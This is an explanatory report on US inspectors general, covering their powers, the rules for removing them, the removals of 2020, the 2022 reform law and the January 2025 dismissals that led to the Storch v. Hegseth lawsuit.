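# Inspectors general, internal watchdogs and the president's power to dismiss them

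## How watchdogs inside the executive branch work

An internal watchdog is an official or body inside the executive branch of the United States government whose job includes checking whether the branch obeys the law. Inspectors general are the most numerous kind. Each leads an office inside an agency, audits and investigates that agency, and reports to the agency's head and to Congress. Two oversight boards and the government's lawyers do related work. The president runs the executive branch and can dismiss most of these watchdogs.

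A president could misuse a secret programme, for example by turning a surveillance system on political opponents or using a classified advanced AI project for private ends. To work out which officials inside the programme could find out, object, stop the misuse or tell Congress, it helps to ask four questions about each watchdog: what can it see, what can it stop, whom can it tell, and who can dismiss it and how fast?

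The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member body with its own statute, reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. The Intelligence Oversight Board (IOB), a small panel established only by executive order, tells the president about intelligence activities that may be unlawful. Agency lawyers advise officials on what the law allows, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) writes opinions that the executive branch treats as binding. Inspectors general have wider investigative powers than any of these, and their statute is much longer.

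### The Inspector General Act of 1978

Seventy inspectors general established by statute were operating in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The model began in the 1970s at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators had found widespread mismanagement and weak audit units. A House committee recommended putting all the department's auditors and investigators under one official, who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programmes. Congress created that post in 1976. Two years later, the Inspector General Act created 12 similar posts. The Senate committee behind the Act wanted to remove the "inherent conflict of interest" that arises when auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit.

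In the large departments, the president nominates the inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice. Section 403 of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires that inspectors general be chosen "without regard to political affiliation", based on integrity and demonstrated ability in a field such as accounting, law or investigations. Within the agency, an inspector general works under the "general supervision" of only the head or, if the head delegates the task, the next in rank. But with some national security exceptions, neither the head nor the deputy may prevent the inspector general from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena.

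The Act also gives inspectors general their own staff, their own lawyers and some protection for their budgets. The president's annual budget must show Congress both the amount each inspector general requested and the amount the president proposes, along with any comment from an inspector general who thinks the proposed amount would "substantially inhibit" the work. These disclosures do not guarantee funding. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service reports, White House budget officials declined to release funds that Congress had already appropriated for the council that coordinates the inspectors general. The council in effect closed for more than a month. Its public archive of reports went offline, as did a number of inspectors general's websites, including portals where the public reports fraud and abuse.

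Almost every inspector general covers a single agency, or an agency and a few attached bodies. Congress has sometimes created special inspectors general to follow one subject across departments, such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but none exists today. The inspector general of the Intelligence Community, who covers programmes under the Director of National Intelligence, comes closest to that role.

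No inspector general covers the White House. The Congressional Research Service's list of all 70 offices has no entry for it, and section 415 of the U.S. Code, which extends some audit duties to federal bodies without an inspector general, expressly excludes the Executive Office of the President. An inspector general can therefore investigate how an agency carried out a presidential order and read whatever the agency received, but can't obtain records of the discussions that produced the order unless the agency has a copy.

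### Access to records and witnesses

Section 406 of the U.S. Code entitles an inspector general to "timely access" to all records and other materials that are available to the agency and relate to its programmes. This right applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Congress can narrow it only with a statute that names the inspector general and expressly limits the access. Grand jury material follows a separate procedure, under which the attorney general may refuse access on listed grounds. Secrecy alone does not justify a refusal, and this is explicit for the Intelligence Community's inspector general, who cannot be denied access solely because material is classified, according to PolicyRisk, a website that reproduces and summarises federal statutes.

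An inspector general can subpoena documents and data from a contractor, a bank or any other outsider, and a federal district court can enforce the subpoena. An inspector general who wants information from a federal agency must use "procedures other than subpoenas", which in practice means asking for it. The Defense Department's inspector general can also subpoena testimony from witnesses other than federal employees, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice.

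An inspector general has a legal right to the agency's own files, which matter most in a case of official misconduct, but cannot get a court order to enforce that right. If someone in the agency unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general must promptly report the refusal to the agency's head, who may have ordered it. Under a 2022 amendment, the inspector general must also notify the relevant committees of Congress if the material has not arrived 30 days after that report. Congress must then decide whether to try to obtain the material.

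The right to request records is also of little use to an inspector general who does not know that a programme exists, so inspectors general depend heavily on employees for information. Section 407 of the U.S. Code lets an inspector general receive employees' complaints about violations of law, abuse of authority or dangers to public safety. The inspector general may not disclose an employee's name without consent unless disclosure becomes unavoidable during the investigation. The section also forbids reprisals, except against an employee who knew the complaint was false or did not care whether it was true. Section 416 gives intelligence employees a further channel. National Security Agency staff who want to bring an "urgent concern" to Congress, for example, can take it to the Defense Department's inspector general.

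### What happens to a finding

An inspector general can investigate and recommend, but cannot order anyone to stop doing anything. Section 406 lets inspectors general obtain records, issue subpoenas, take sworn statements, hire staff and enter into contracts. It does not let them halt a programme, freeze its funds, or overrule or dismiss an official.

After an inspector general makes a recommendation, the agency's head has six months to decide how to respond and twelve months from the date of the report to carry out that decision. Under section 405 of the U.S. Code, if managers conclude that no action is necessary, that conclusion counts as the "final action". If the head accepts a recommendation but does not carry it out, the inspector general keeps listing it in reports until someone deals with it.

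An inspector general with reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law must promptly report the matter to the attorney general, whose department decides whether to prosecute. Many inspectors general employ agents who carry firearms, make arrests and seek search warrants. The attorney general grants these police powers and can suspend them for breach of the department's guidelines, and courts cannot review that decision. In a case that implicated the president, a member of the president's cabinet would control both the prosecution and the agents' powers.

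There is a reasonable case for keeping inspectors general this weak. An auditor who could give orders would soon be auditing their results. For much the same reason, the House committee of the 1970s wanted an official who ran no programmes. The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about recent schemes that involve inspectors general in designing anti-fraud controls they may later have to criticise. Democratic accountability is another argument, because shutting down a military or intelligence programme can lead to deaths, and voters can hold a president answerable for that decision in a way they cannot hold an auditor. But the arrangement depends on a superior who wants to know about wrongdoing. When the agency's head is carrying out the president's wishes, the inspector general is making recommendations to someone who has already decided what to do.

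This is why the second line of reporting, to Congress, matters so much. Inspectors general routinely report through semiannual reports, which they complete by April 30 and October 31, each covering the six months that ended a month earlier. The agency's head has 30 days to send the report to Congress, with comments but without changes, and another 60 days to make it public. The report must also describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the office's independence, including through its budget or by delaying access to information. If an inspector general learned of an abuse in the first week of October and reported it only this way, the committees might not read about it until the end of the following May.

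An inspector general must send any document recommending corrective action to the agency's head and the congressional committees concerned, and must post it online within three days of delivering the final version.

In emergencies, an inspector general can use the "seven-day letter". An inspector general who becomes aware of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" reports them immediately to the agency's head, who must send the report, unaltered, to the appropriate congressional committees within seven calendar days, together with any comments. The procedure does not suspend the conduct described in the letter, so the programme can continue during and after the seven days. The agency head responsible for forwarding the letter may also be the official it accuses. A head who withheld it would be breaking the law, but only Congress and the inspector general would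 be in a position to notice.

A report on a secret programme can be shown to fewer people. The Act does not authorise public disclosure of classified information, and the inspectors general of the CIA and the Intelligence Community have no statutory duty to publish their reports. Under section 405, however, nothing in the Act permits withholding information from Congress or its committees, apart from certain tax records.

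### The power to block an investigation

The ban on interference has exceptions in some agencies, most importantly the Defense Department. Section 408 of title 5 puts the department's inspector general under the "authority, direction, and control" of the Secretary of Defense for any audit, investigation or subpoena that requires access to information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The Secretary may forbid the inspector general to begin, continue or finish such work, or to see the information, after determining that national security interests require it.

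In *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the heads of six agencies had a power of this kind under the Inspector General Act, and that the CIA's Director had one under a separate law. The six agencies were Defense, Treasury, Homeland Security, Justice, the Postal Service and the Federal Reserve. Congress has since given such a power to the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Energy, and has given the Secretary of Defense a second one over four intelligence agencies inside the Defense Department.

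| Who can block | Whose work | When Congress hears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secretary of Defense | Defense Department inspector general | Inspector general reports the block within 30 days; Secretary gives reasons within 30 days after that |
| Secretary of Defense, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence | Inspectors general of the Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, National Reconnaissance Office and National Security Agency | Secretary gives reasons within 7 days |
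| CIA Director | CIA inspector general | Director gives reasons within 7 days |
| Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence Community inspector general | Director sends a statement within 7 days |
| Secretary of Energy (access to certain material only) | Energy Department inspector general | Secretary gives the inspector general reasons within 7 days; inspector general tells Congress within 30 days of receiving them |
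| Attorney General | Justice Department inspector general | Inspector general forwards the attorney general's reasons within 30 days of receiving them |
| Secretaries of the Treasury and of Homeland Security; Federal Reserve chair | Their inspectors general | Notice to Congress under a process similar to Defense's |
| Governors of the Postal Service | Postal Service inspector general | Inspector general forwards the governors' reasons within 30 days of receiving them |

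The grounds for blocking an inspector general's work differ by agency. Under the U.S. Code, the CIA Director must find that a block is necessary to protect "vital national security interests", and the U.S. Code (2021) sets the same test for the Director of National Intelligence. Section 413 of the U.S. Code sets a looser test for the attorney general, who must find that a block is necessary to prevent "significant impairment to the national interests". The U.S. Code provision for the Treasury uses the same phrase and also lets the Secretary shield policy deliberations that might move markets. At Homeland Security, the subjects protected by section 417 of the U.S. Code include matters that could endanger people under Secret Service protection. The Energy Secretary has the narrowest power. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* lets the Secretary keep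 nuclear secrets and intelligence from the inspector general, but does not expressly let the Secretary forbid an investigation.

Congress had good reason to grant these exceptions, since an audit of a live operation widens the circle of people who know about it, and a badly timed interview could expose a source. Congress also required notice to the committees when an agency head blocks an investigation, and learning that the CIA's Director has stopped an inquiry gives them a strong hint about where to look. The weakness is that these agency heads judge for themselves whether national security requires a block, and they are often responsible for the programme under investigation.

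The deadlines for notifying Congress also vary. When the Secretary of Defense blocks an inspector general, Congress should learn of it within 30 days but may wait 60 for the reasons. At the Energy Department, the first notice may take 37 days. In the surveillance example, if the system belonged to the National Security Agency and the Secretary of Defense stopped that agency's own inspector general, the Secretary would owe the armed services and intelligence committees a classified explanation within a week. If the department-wide inspector general were investigating instead, the Secretary would have 60 days to explain. An agency that delays without formally invoking its power to block triggers none of these notices, and the inspector general has to fall back on the slower procedure for refused requests.

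### Appointment and dismissal

The president appoints 35 of the 70 inspectors general, with the Senate's consent. These include the inspectors general of the Departments of Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, the CIA and the Intelligence Community. Agency heads appoint the other 35. Thirty work in smaller or more specialised bodies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and five work for agencies of Congress, such as the Library of Congress.

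Whoever appoints an inspector general can generally also dismiss them. The president may dismiss the 35 presidential appointees for any reason. An agency's head may dismiss an inspector general whom the head appointed, but if a board or commission runs the agency, two thirds of its members must agree in writing. Where an agency has a single head whom the president can dismiss, its inspector general may be only slightly better protected from the president than a presidential appointee. For example, the president can tell the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency to dismiss its inspector general, and can replace the director for refusing.

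*At-will removal* is dismissal for any reason or none. *For-cause protection* is a legal rule that allows an official to be dismissed only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. Of the 70 inspectors general, only the Postal Service's has this protection. That official serves a seven-year term and can be removed only for cause and with the written agreement of at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of the Postal Regulatory Commission.

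The other inspectors general in the executive branch are protected only by a delay. The president or the agency's head must give Congress written reasons 30 days before removing one of them. For the five who work for agencies of Congress, the statutes require a written explanation but do not expressly require advance notice. The Congressional Research Service (2025) dates the 30-day notice requirement to 2008, and a 2022 law requires a fuller explanation. For the inspectors general of the CIA and the Intelligence Community, the notice goes only to the intelligence committees. The month gives Congress time to object and the inspector general time to finish a report or brief a committee. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* observes that the Act does not appear to put any substantive limit on why a president may dismiss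 an inspector general.

Whether Congress could impose such a limit depends partly on the officer's rank. A *principal officer*, such as the Secretary of Defense, is appointed by the president with the Senate's consent and answers only to the president. An *inferior officer* has a supervisor below the president. Inspectors general in the large departments go through Senate confirmation, as cabinet secretaries do, but they work under their secretary's general supervision, which makes them inferior officers under this definition.

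People who have studied the inspectors general disagree about whether more of them should have for-cause protection. Supporters argue that it would prevent arbitrary or political dismissals. Opponents answer that it might stop a president or agency head from removing an inspector general who is bad at the job, and that investigators who can't be dismissed aren't accountable to anyone. The unitary executive theory underlies this practical dispute. It holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. The Supreme Court addressed that argument in its 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

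There is a similar disagreement about who should appoint inspectors general. Gary Kepplinger, then GAO's general counsel, argued in 2009 that an inspector general is more independent when the appointing authority is further from the agency under audit, which favours presidential appointment. His argument is persuasive when the suspect is a bureau chief or a cabinet secretary, but there is no such distance when the suspect is the president, who chose the investigator and can dismiss them with only 30 days' notice.

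## The removals of inspectors general in 2020 and the law of 2022

Congress meant the 30-day notice requirement to let it question a removal before it took effect. President Donald Trump's actions in the spring of 2020 showed how little that delay could achieve. Within six weeks he moved to dismiss two Senate-confirmed inspectors general, replaced two acting ones, and publicly attacked another whose report he disliked. His lawyers defended the dismissals partly by citing the actions of two earlier presidents.

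### The precedents of 1981 and 2009

Ronald Reagan dismissed every inspector general on the day he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) counts 15, both confirmed and acting. The Act had no waiting period at the time. In his *Letter to the Speaker of the House and the President Pro Tempore* (1981), Reagan listed twelve agencies whose inspectors general he had removed and wrote that he needed the "fullest confidence" in each appointee. He acknowledged that some of those leaving might be in the middle of investigations, and invited them to compete for their old jobs.

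L. H. Fountain, chair of the House committee that oversaw the inspectors general, and the committee's senior minority member objected that the dismissals could politicise the job. The dispute faded after March 26, when Reagan announced six appointments. According to the Reagan Library (1981), five of the six had been inspectors general before; three returned to the same agency and two went to different ones. Fountain said the reappointments had eased his concerns, but he thought the dismissals had done lasting damage by making inspectors general look like political appointees who expect to leave with each administration. The Congressional Research Service reports that inspectors general stayed in their posts through later presidential transitions until 2025.

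The second precedent involved one official, Gerald Walpin, a George W. Bush appointee who was inspector general of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs the AmeriCorps volunteer programme. In June 2009 his office was contesting a settlement with a mayor over alleged misuse of AmeriCorps money. Youth Today reported that a week before his removal he had also questioned the eligibility of the largest AmeriCorps programme. By Walpin's account, a White House lawyer phoned him on June 10 and gave him an hour to resign. He would not decide, and the same day the White House put him on leave and cut off his access to his office, staff and email. The next day, President Barack Obama told Congress that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Walpin, and gave no other reason.

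According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the acting US attorney in the mayor's district had found Walpin's conclusions overstated and had referred his conduct to the inspectors general's own disciplinary body. The White House later told senators that the corporation's bipartisan board had unanimously requested a review of Walpin after a meeting at which he seemed confused and disoriented. It gave this account only after three senators had asked for a better explanation.

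Walpin sued to get his job back, but the federal appeals court in Washington held that he had no clear right to it (Judge Henderson, *Gerald Walpin v. Corporation for National and Community Services*, 2011). Walpin argued that the White House had in effect removed him on June 10, before Congress had any notice. The court answered that paid leave is not removal, and that he had stayed on the payroll until July 18, more than 30 days after the notice. The Act postponed his removal but did not give him a right to keep working during the notice period. Walpin also argued that Obama had given no real reason. The court held that citing lost confidence satisfied the "minimal statutory mandate" to state one.

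Walpin's case was harder to win because he asked for a writ of mandamus, which compels an official to perform a duty and which courts grant only when that duty is clear and indisputable. He had not argued in the lower court that he should at least get a declaration that the removal was unlawful, so the appeals court did not consider it. Even so, the ruling gave later presidents a procedure they could use. They could send Congress a sentence about lost confidence and lock the inspector general out of the office during the 30 days.

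### April and May 2020

Trump followed that procedure with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the Intelligence Community. In 2019 Atkinson had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint concerning Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine, and the complaint led to Trump's impeachment. On April 3, 2020, Trump notified the intelligence committees that he would remove Atkinson, and he put him on leave for the 30 days. Axios' *Trump ousting intelligence community inspector general* (2020) quotes the letter, which repeated Obama's two sentences about Walpin almost word for word. At a briefing the next day, Trump called Atkinson "a total disgrace" who had taken "a fake report" to Congress. CNN's *Former intelligence community watchdog addresses recent firing* (2020) quotes a statement in which Atkinson said it was hard not to think he had lost the president's confidence by doing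 his legal duty.

Trump replaced Atkinson under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets a president choose certain officials to fill a vacant Senate-confirmed post temporarily. He chose Thomas Monheim, a former prosecutor and military judge who had been general counsel of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Monheim came from one of the agencies that the office oversees rather than from an inspector general's staff.

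Glenn Fine, who had led the Defense Department's inspector general office since 2016 without Senate confirmation, lost his position three days later. On March 30 a council of inspectors general had picked him to chair the committee overseeing the $2 trillion pandemic relief package. The relief law required the council to choose an existing inspector general (Michigan Public, 2020). On April 6 Trump named Sean O'Donnell, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as acting inspector general at Defense, and nominated Jason Abend to the permanent post. O'Donnell kept his EPA job. *Trump orders DOD watchdog sidelined* (Bertuca, 2020) reported that Fine went back to being principal deputy and so could no longer chair the pandemic committee. He later left the department.

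This method required no notice or reasons, because the notice requirement covered the removal of an inspector general, not the replacement of an acting one. It also ended Fine's role in an oversight body that the president did not appoint.

The appointment was also unlawful on other grounds. The Vacancies Act lets an acting official serve for 210 days, with extensions while the Senate considers a first or second nominee and a further period when a new president takes office. The Defense post had been vacant since January 2016, and Obama had already nominated Fine for it twice. According to GAO's *Department of Defense, Office of Inspector General* (2022), the time limit for any acting official, including Fine, expired in November 2017. O'Donnell's service from April 2020 until the end of Trump's term therefore broke the Act, as did his service under President Joe Biden from November 2021.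 By the time GAO issued this decision in June 2022, O'Donnell had held the post for more than two years. The Act voids the actions of acting officials who serve unlawfully, but this penalty does not apply to inspectors general.

Also on April 6, the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services, led by acting head Christi Grimm, published a survey in which hospitals reported shortages of virus tests and equipment. Trump called the report a "Fake Dossier" on Twitter and accused Grimm of being an Obama appointee, according to a letter from House committee chairs. Grimm had served under presidents of both parties, and Fox News' *President Trump makes late-night announcement about firing man with ties to impeachment* noted that Trump's administration had promoted her. In May, Trump announced a nominee for the permanent post, as any president may do when a post is vacant,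 but did not replace Grimm as acting head that spring.

On Friday, May 15, Trump changed the leadership of two more offices. At the Department of Transportation, where the confirmed inspector general had retired earlier in the year, he replaced the acting inspector general, Mitch Behm, with Howard Elliott. Elliott already ran the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, part of the department, so he took charge of the office that audits his own agency. As with Fine, Trump gave Congress no reasons. He announced a nominee for the permanent post the same day.

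Trump gave notice that he would remove Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general, again citing lost confidence, and put him on leave. Linick's office had been investigating Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, who had recommended the removal. According to WORLD's *Grassley's latest stand on inspector general removals*, one inquiry concerned arms sales to Saudi Arabia that Pompeo had authorised over Congress's objections, and another allegations that he and his wife had a political appointee run personal errands. Stephen Akard, who ran the State Department's Office of Foreign Missions, temporarily replaced Linick.

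Elliott and Akard reportedly planned to keep their existing jobs. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who had long defended inspectors general, warned Trump in a letter that such a successor would still report to the department's secretary while having access to all the office's confidential material, including the names of whistleblowers (Grassley, 2020). An employee who had complained about the secretary in confidence would then have to trust one of the secretary's subordinates.

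### The administration's defence

The White House (2020) replied to Grassley on May 26 in a letter from its counsel, Pat Cipollone. He argued mainly from the unitary executive theory that a president who must supervise inspectors general has a right and a duty to remove those in whom he has lost confidence. The Inspector General Act expressly allows the president to remove an inspector general, and the House committee that worked on the original bill expected that he could do so "at any time". Cipollone added that Trump had followed the notice requirement even though administrations of both parties had doubted whether Congress could impose it.

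The worry about unaccountable investigators gives this argument real weight, because nobody below the president can dismiss an inspector general whom the president appointed.

The White House was largely right about Atkinson and Linick on the narrower legal question. The Act then required only "reasons", and the appeals court had accepted the same phrase about confidence and the same use of paid leave. Grassley answered that the Senate committee behind the 2008 law had intended the notice requirement to prevent political removals, and had described the proper grounds as failure of duty or personal discredit. But Congress had not written those grounds into the statute. The White House did not discuss Fine, whose replacement turned out to be unlawful, in its letter.

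The record offers less support for the claim that the president had simply lost trust in these officials. Grassley wrote to Trump in April and again in May, but the May 26 reply still gave no specific reasons. On June 4, Grassley blocked two of Trump's nominees, one to lead the National Counterterrorism Center and the other for a senior State Department post. The reasons came on June 12, more than a month after Atkinson's 30 days had ended and about two days before Linick's were due to end.

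The official explanation for Atkinson's removal was a transcript of Trump's remarks to the press. Grassley (2020), in *Statement of Senator Charles E. Grassley*, inferred from it that Trump objected to how quickly Atkinson had sent the complaint to Congress, or to his part in the impeachment generally. The law had given Atkinson 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and did not require a full investigation first. Trump had some legal support, since the Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern" under the law. Grassley accepted that lawyers disagreed on this, but did not think the stated reasons justified the removal.

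The State Department listed four complaints about Linick, all connected with a leak to a reporter about one of his office's reports. It said, among other things, that he had personally chosen the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate the leak and had refused to give the State Department's leaders a copy of the results. Grassley noted that inspectors general routinely check each other's work and might well withhold internal papers from the agency under review. The department sent its complaints to the inspectors general's council on June 8, more than three weeks after Trump announced the removal. Linick said he had told top officials about the Pompeo inquiry shortly before losing his job, according to the Whistleblowers Blog. CBS News' *Grassley blocks 2 Trump nominees over refusal to explain watchdog firings* reported that Pompeo denied retaliating. Pompeo had recommended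 the removal while Linick was investigating him, although the timing does not prove his motive.

Walpin's case suggests that the stock phrase about confidence was a problem because Congress could not tell from it whether a president was removing a bad inspector general or an inconvenient one. A bipartisan board had doubted Walpin's capacity to serve, while Atkinson had forwarded a complaint within a legal deadline, yet Congress received nearly the same two sentences about both.

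Grassley lifted his holds once he had the letters, because he wanted the president to comply with the notice requirement and did not dispute the president's power to remove inspectors general. He had also blocked a nominee in 2009 over Walpin's removal. Neither effort got an inspector general reinstated. On June 18, 2020, he announced a bill to clarify the statute.

### What Congress changed in 2022

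In June 2021 the House of Representatives passed *HR 2662* by 221 votes to 182. Besides requiring better explanations for removals, the bill would have given inspectors general for-cause protection, allowing their removal only on listed grounds such as documented neglect of duty, abuse of authority and inefficiency. In November the Senate's homeland security committee removed that protection, on a proposal from its Democratic chair and its senior Republican, and approved the rest by voice vote. Congress then enacted much of what remained in the annual defence bill, as the Securing Inspector General Independence Act of 2022, which became law on December 23, 2022.

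The Act's amendments appear in the notes to section 403 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. The first replaces "reasons" with "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". A bare statement of lost confidence, which was enough in *Walpin*, no longer suffices because it is neither detailed nor specific to the case. If an inquiry into the inspector general relates to the removal, the president must also identify who is conducting it and, if it is finished, report its findings. Under these rules, Obama would have had to tell Congress about the disciplinary referral at the outset.

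The 2022 law still lets the president choose the grounds for removal. A president could write that an inspector general had sent a complaint to Congress too quickly, and that would be a detailed and case-specific reason. Requiring a written reason may deter some removals and gives Congress something to check, but it does not prevent removals made for bad motives.

Under the amendments, only the president may now put a presidentially appointed inspector general on leave, and must ordinarily give Congress a detailed rationale 15 days beforehand. During the 30 days before a removal, the president may not put the inspector general on leave without finding that the inspector general's presence poses one of four threats. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Inspector General Independence and Empowerment Act* (2022) describes these as danger to people, destruction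 of evidence, danger to government property, and harm to other legitimate government interests.

When no such threat exists, this gives inspectors general most of what Walpin, Atkinson and Linick lost when they were locked out. For example, an inspector general investigating the misuse of a surveillance system would keep access to the office and its files for another month.

But the president decides whether a threat exists, and "legitimate government interests" could cover many situations. Biden relied on that ground in March 2024, in the first removal under the new law, when he notified Congress that he would remove Martin Dickman, the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, and put him on leave the same day. Biden again wrote that he had lost his "fullest confidence", but this time the White House also reported that the inspectors general's disciplinary committee had found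 credible evidence that Dickman had abused staff and tried to impede its investigation. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024) that this gave Congress more information than earlier notices had, but Grassley still considered it insufficient.

The leave clause has another gap. It bars ordinary leave only in the 30 days before a removal and does not itself limit how long leave can last. A president could apparently give 15 days' notice and then keep an inspector general away from work without ever starting a removal.

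The longest amendments concern who may take over. When a Senate-confirmed inspector general can no longer serve, the "first assistant" steps in. The first assistant is the person in the office whom the inspector general has designated in writing or, if no one has been designated, the principal deputy or deputy. The president may choose someone else only from the staff of an inspector general's office. That person must be senior, have relevant skills and have worked in such an office for at least 90 days of the previous year, though the 90-day rule does not apply to someone who is already an inspector general. The president must also give Congress 30 days' notice and explain why the person already filling in should not continue. While an inspector general is on leave, any replacement for the first assistant must come from the same office.

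These rules would have excluded Elliott and Akard, who came from posts under the secretaries whose departments they were to oversee. They would also have excluded Monheim, because the career the White House described included no work for an inspector general. The rules also protect an investigation from an abrupt change of control, because the first assistant is likely to know about it already.

The 2022 rules would only have delayed Fine's replacement by O'Donnell. Trump would have had to justify his choice to Congress, and Fine would have stayed for another month, but after that he could have lost both the Defense post and the pandemic committee. O'Donnell was a Senate-confirmed inspector general, and the Act still lets such a person run a second office as its acting head. Biden used this option in 2024, when he chose the inspector general of the Tennessee Valley Authority to fill in at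 the Railroad Retirement Board.

It is also unclear whether the succession rule covers dismissal, which it does not mention. The rule applies when an inspector general "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job. The Biden administration evidently thought that dismissal counted, because it relied on the rule in Dickman's case. An administration that wanted an outsider could argue that a dismissed inspector general is not "unable" to serve, so the limits on successors do not apply.

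The law also requires the acting inspector general to tell Congress, within 15 days of a removal, what the office was working on when the inspector general left. This makes it harder to drop an investigation quietly, although the president may have chosen the person who writes the report. The Senate committee's version of the package also required a president who had left a post without a nominee for 210 days to explain why and give a target date for a nomination. Long vacancies had made it possible to displace acting officials. When GAO issued its decision, the Defense Department had been without a confirmed inspector general for more than six years.

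The Act left the president's power to dismiss inspectors general in place. None of these amendments gives a dismissed inspector general a right to return, or lets Congress delay a removal because it finds the president's reasons inadequate. If a president ignored the notice requirement, as Trump did in January 2025, Congress would have to rely on the courts or on the kind of pressure that Grassley used.

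## The dismissal of seventeen inspectors general in January 2025

On the evening of Friday, January 24, 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general at once and sent Congress nothing. In 2020 he had removed them one or two at a time and sent Congress a letter about each confirmed one. Each of the 17 received the same two-sentence email from Sergio Gor, the White House's director of presidential personnel. Gor wrote that "due to changing priorities" he was terminating the recipient's position "effective immediately", and added a line of thanks. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak 2026), a report for Public Citizen, an advocacy group strongly critical of the dismissals, reproduces the text.

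The agency heads then cut off the dismissed inspectors general from official devices, networks and buildings, according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file on the lawsuit that followed. The inspectors general therefore lost the 30 days in which they could have finished reports or briefed committees.

Trump called the dismissals "a very common thing to do" and said of the inspectors general, "They're not my people." In a statement, the White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system against their political enemies". Neither explanation addressed any individual's conduct, although the 2022 law requires detailed reasons for each case. Grassley and Durbin (2025), the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump on January 28 asking him to provide the missing notice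 and reasons "immediately". Trump had not replied eight months later, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*.

The only comparable event was Reagan's dismissal of every inspector general in 1981. Reagan's reasoning applies to any new president, who has to answer for the executive branch and may want people he trusts in posts with access to all of an agency's files. But no later president had followed his example before 2025, and Reagan's dismissals broke no notice requirement because none existed in 1981.

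### Which agencies lost their inspectors general

The first reports put the number of agencies at 12 or more (Fortune, 2025). An administration official then confirmed 17 dismissals to Pandolfo and Tomlinson (2025). A week after the dismissal emails, a letter to Trump put the number of offices at 18 or more (U.S. Senate, 2025). It listed the Departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Education, Energy, Health and Human Services, Housing and Urban Development, Interior, Labor, State, Transportation, the Treasury and Veterans Affairs. It also listed the Environmental Protection Agency, the Office of Personnel Management, the Small Business Administration, the Social Security Administration and the special inspector general for Afghanistan.

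Thirteen of the fifteen cabinet departments are on that list. Trump left the inspectors general at the other two, Justice and Homeland Security, in place, as Stars and Stripes (2025) noted. The list includes Defense and Energy, the departments most likely to host a government project to build advanced AI. It does not include the inspectors general of the CIA, the National Security Agency or the Intelligence Community, though Trump appointees have since taken over the CIA and Intelligence Community posts.

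The dismissals did not follow party lines closely. Trump dismissed Teri Donaldson, the Energy Department's inspector general, who had just published a harsh report on a 2023 road trip by Jennifer Granholm, Biden's Energy Secretary. Donaldson had also urged the department's loan office to stop lending because of possible conflicts of interest. Trump also dismissed Sean O'Donnell, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general, whom he had put in charge of the Pentagon's inspector general's office in 2020. Some Democrats had thought O'Donnell too close to Trump, according to E&E News' *Trump fires agency watchdogs, sparks partisan rancor*, but he had often clashed with Trump's appointees at the agency.

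Some critics suspected a more specific motive. The watchdog group American Oversight pointed out that the Defense Department's inspector general, Robert Storch, had opened a review of SpaceX in late 2024. Elon Musk, who runs the company, was then a close ally of Trump. That may have made Storch's removal convenient, but interfering with the SpaceX review did not require dismissing the inspectors general of Agriculture and Education as well. The breadth of the dismissals fits better with a general wish to remove inherited officials.

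### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued on February 12, 2025, in the federal district court in Washington. Storch was the first named plaintiff. The others were Michael Missal of Veterans Affairs, Christi Grimm of Health and Human Services, Cardell Richardson of State, Sandra Bruce of Education, Phyllis Fong of Agriculture, Larry Turner of Labor and Hannibal Ware of the Small Business Administration. Trump had attacked Grimm's hospital survey in 2020.

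The plaintiffs claimed that Trump had broken the Inspector General Act by not telling Congress 30 days in advance and by giving no substantive, case-specific rationale for the dismissals. They asked the court to declare that the dismissals had no legal effect and that they were still the lawful inspectors general. They also sought back pay and an injunction to stop the government from obstructing their work.

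The government's lawyers replied that the Act's limits on removal unconstitutionally restricted the president's power to dismiss executive officials. Under the unitary executive theory, even a 30-day wait matters because it forces the president to let someone he no longer trusts use executive power, including the power to issue subpoenas and direct armed agents. A defender of the Act can answer that the president still decides whom to remove and why, and that Congress routinely sets procedures for executive officials. Florida filed a brief supporting the government, and a group of senators filed one supporting the plaintiffs.

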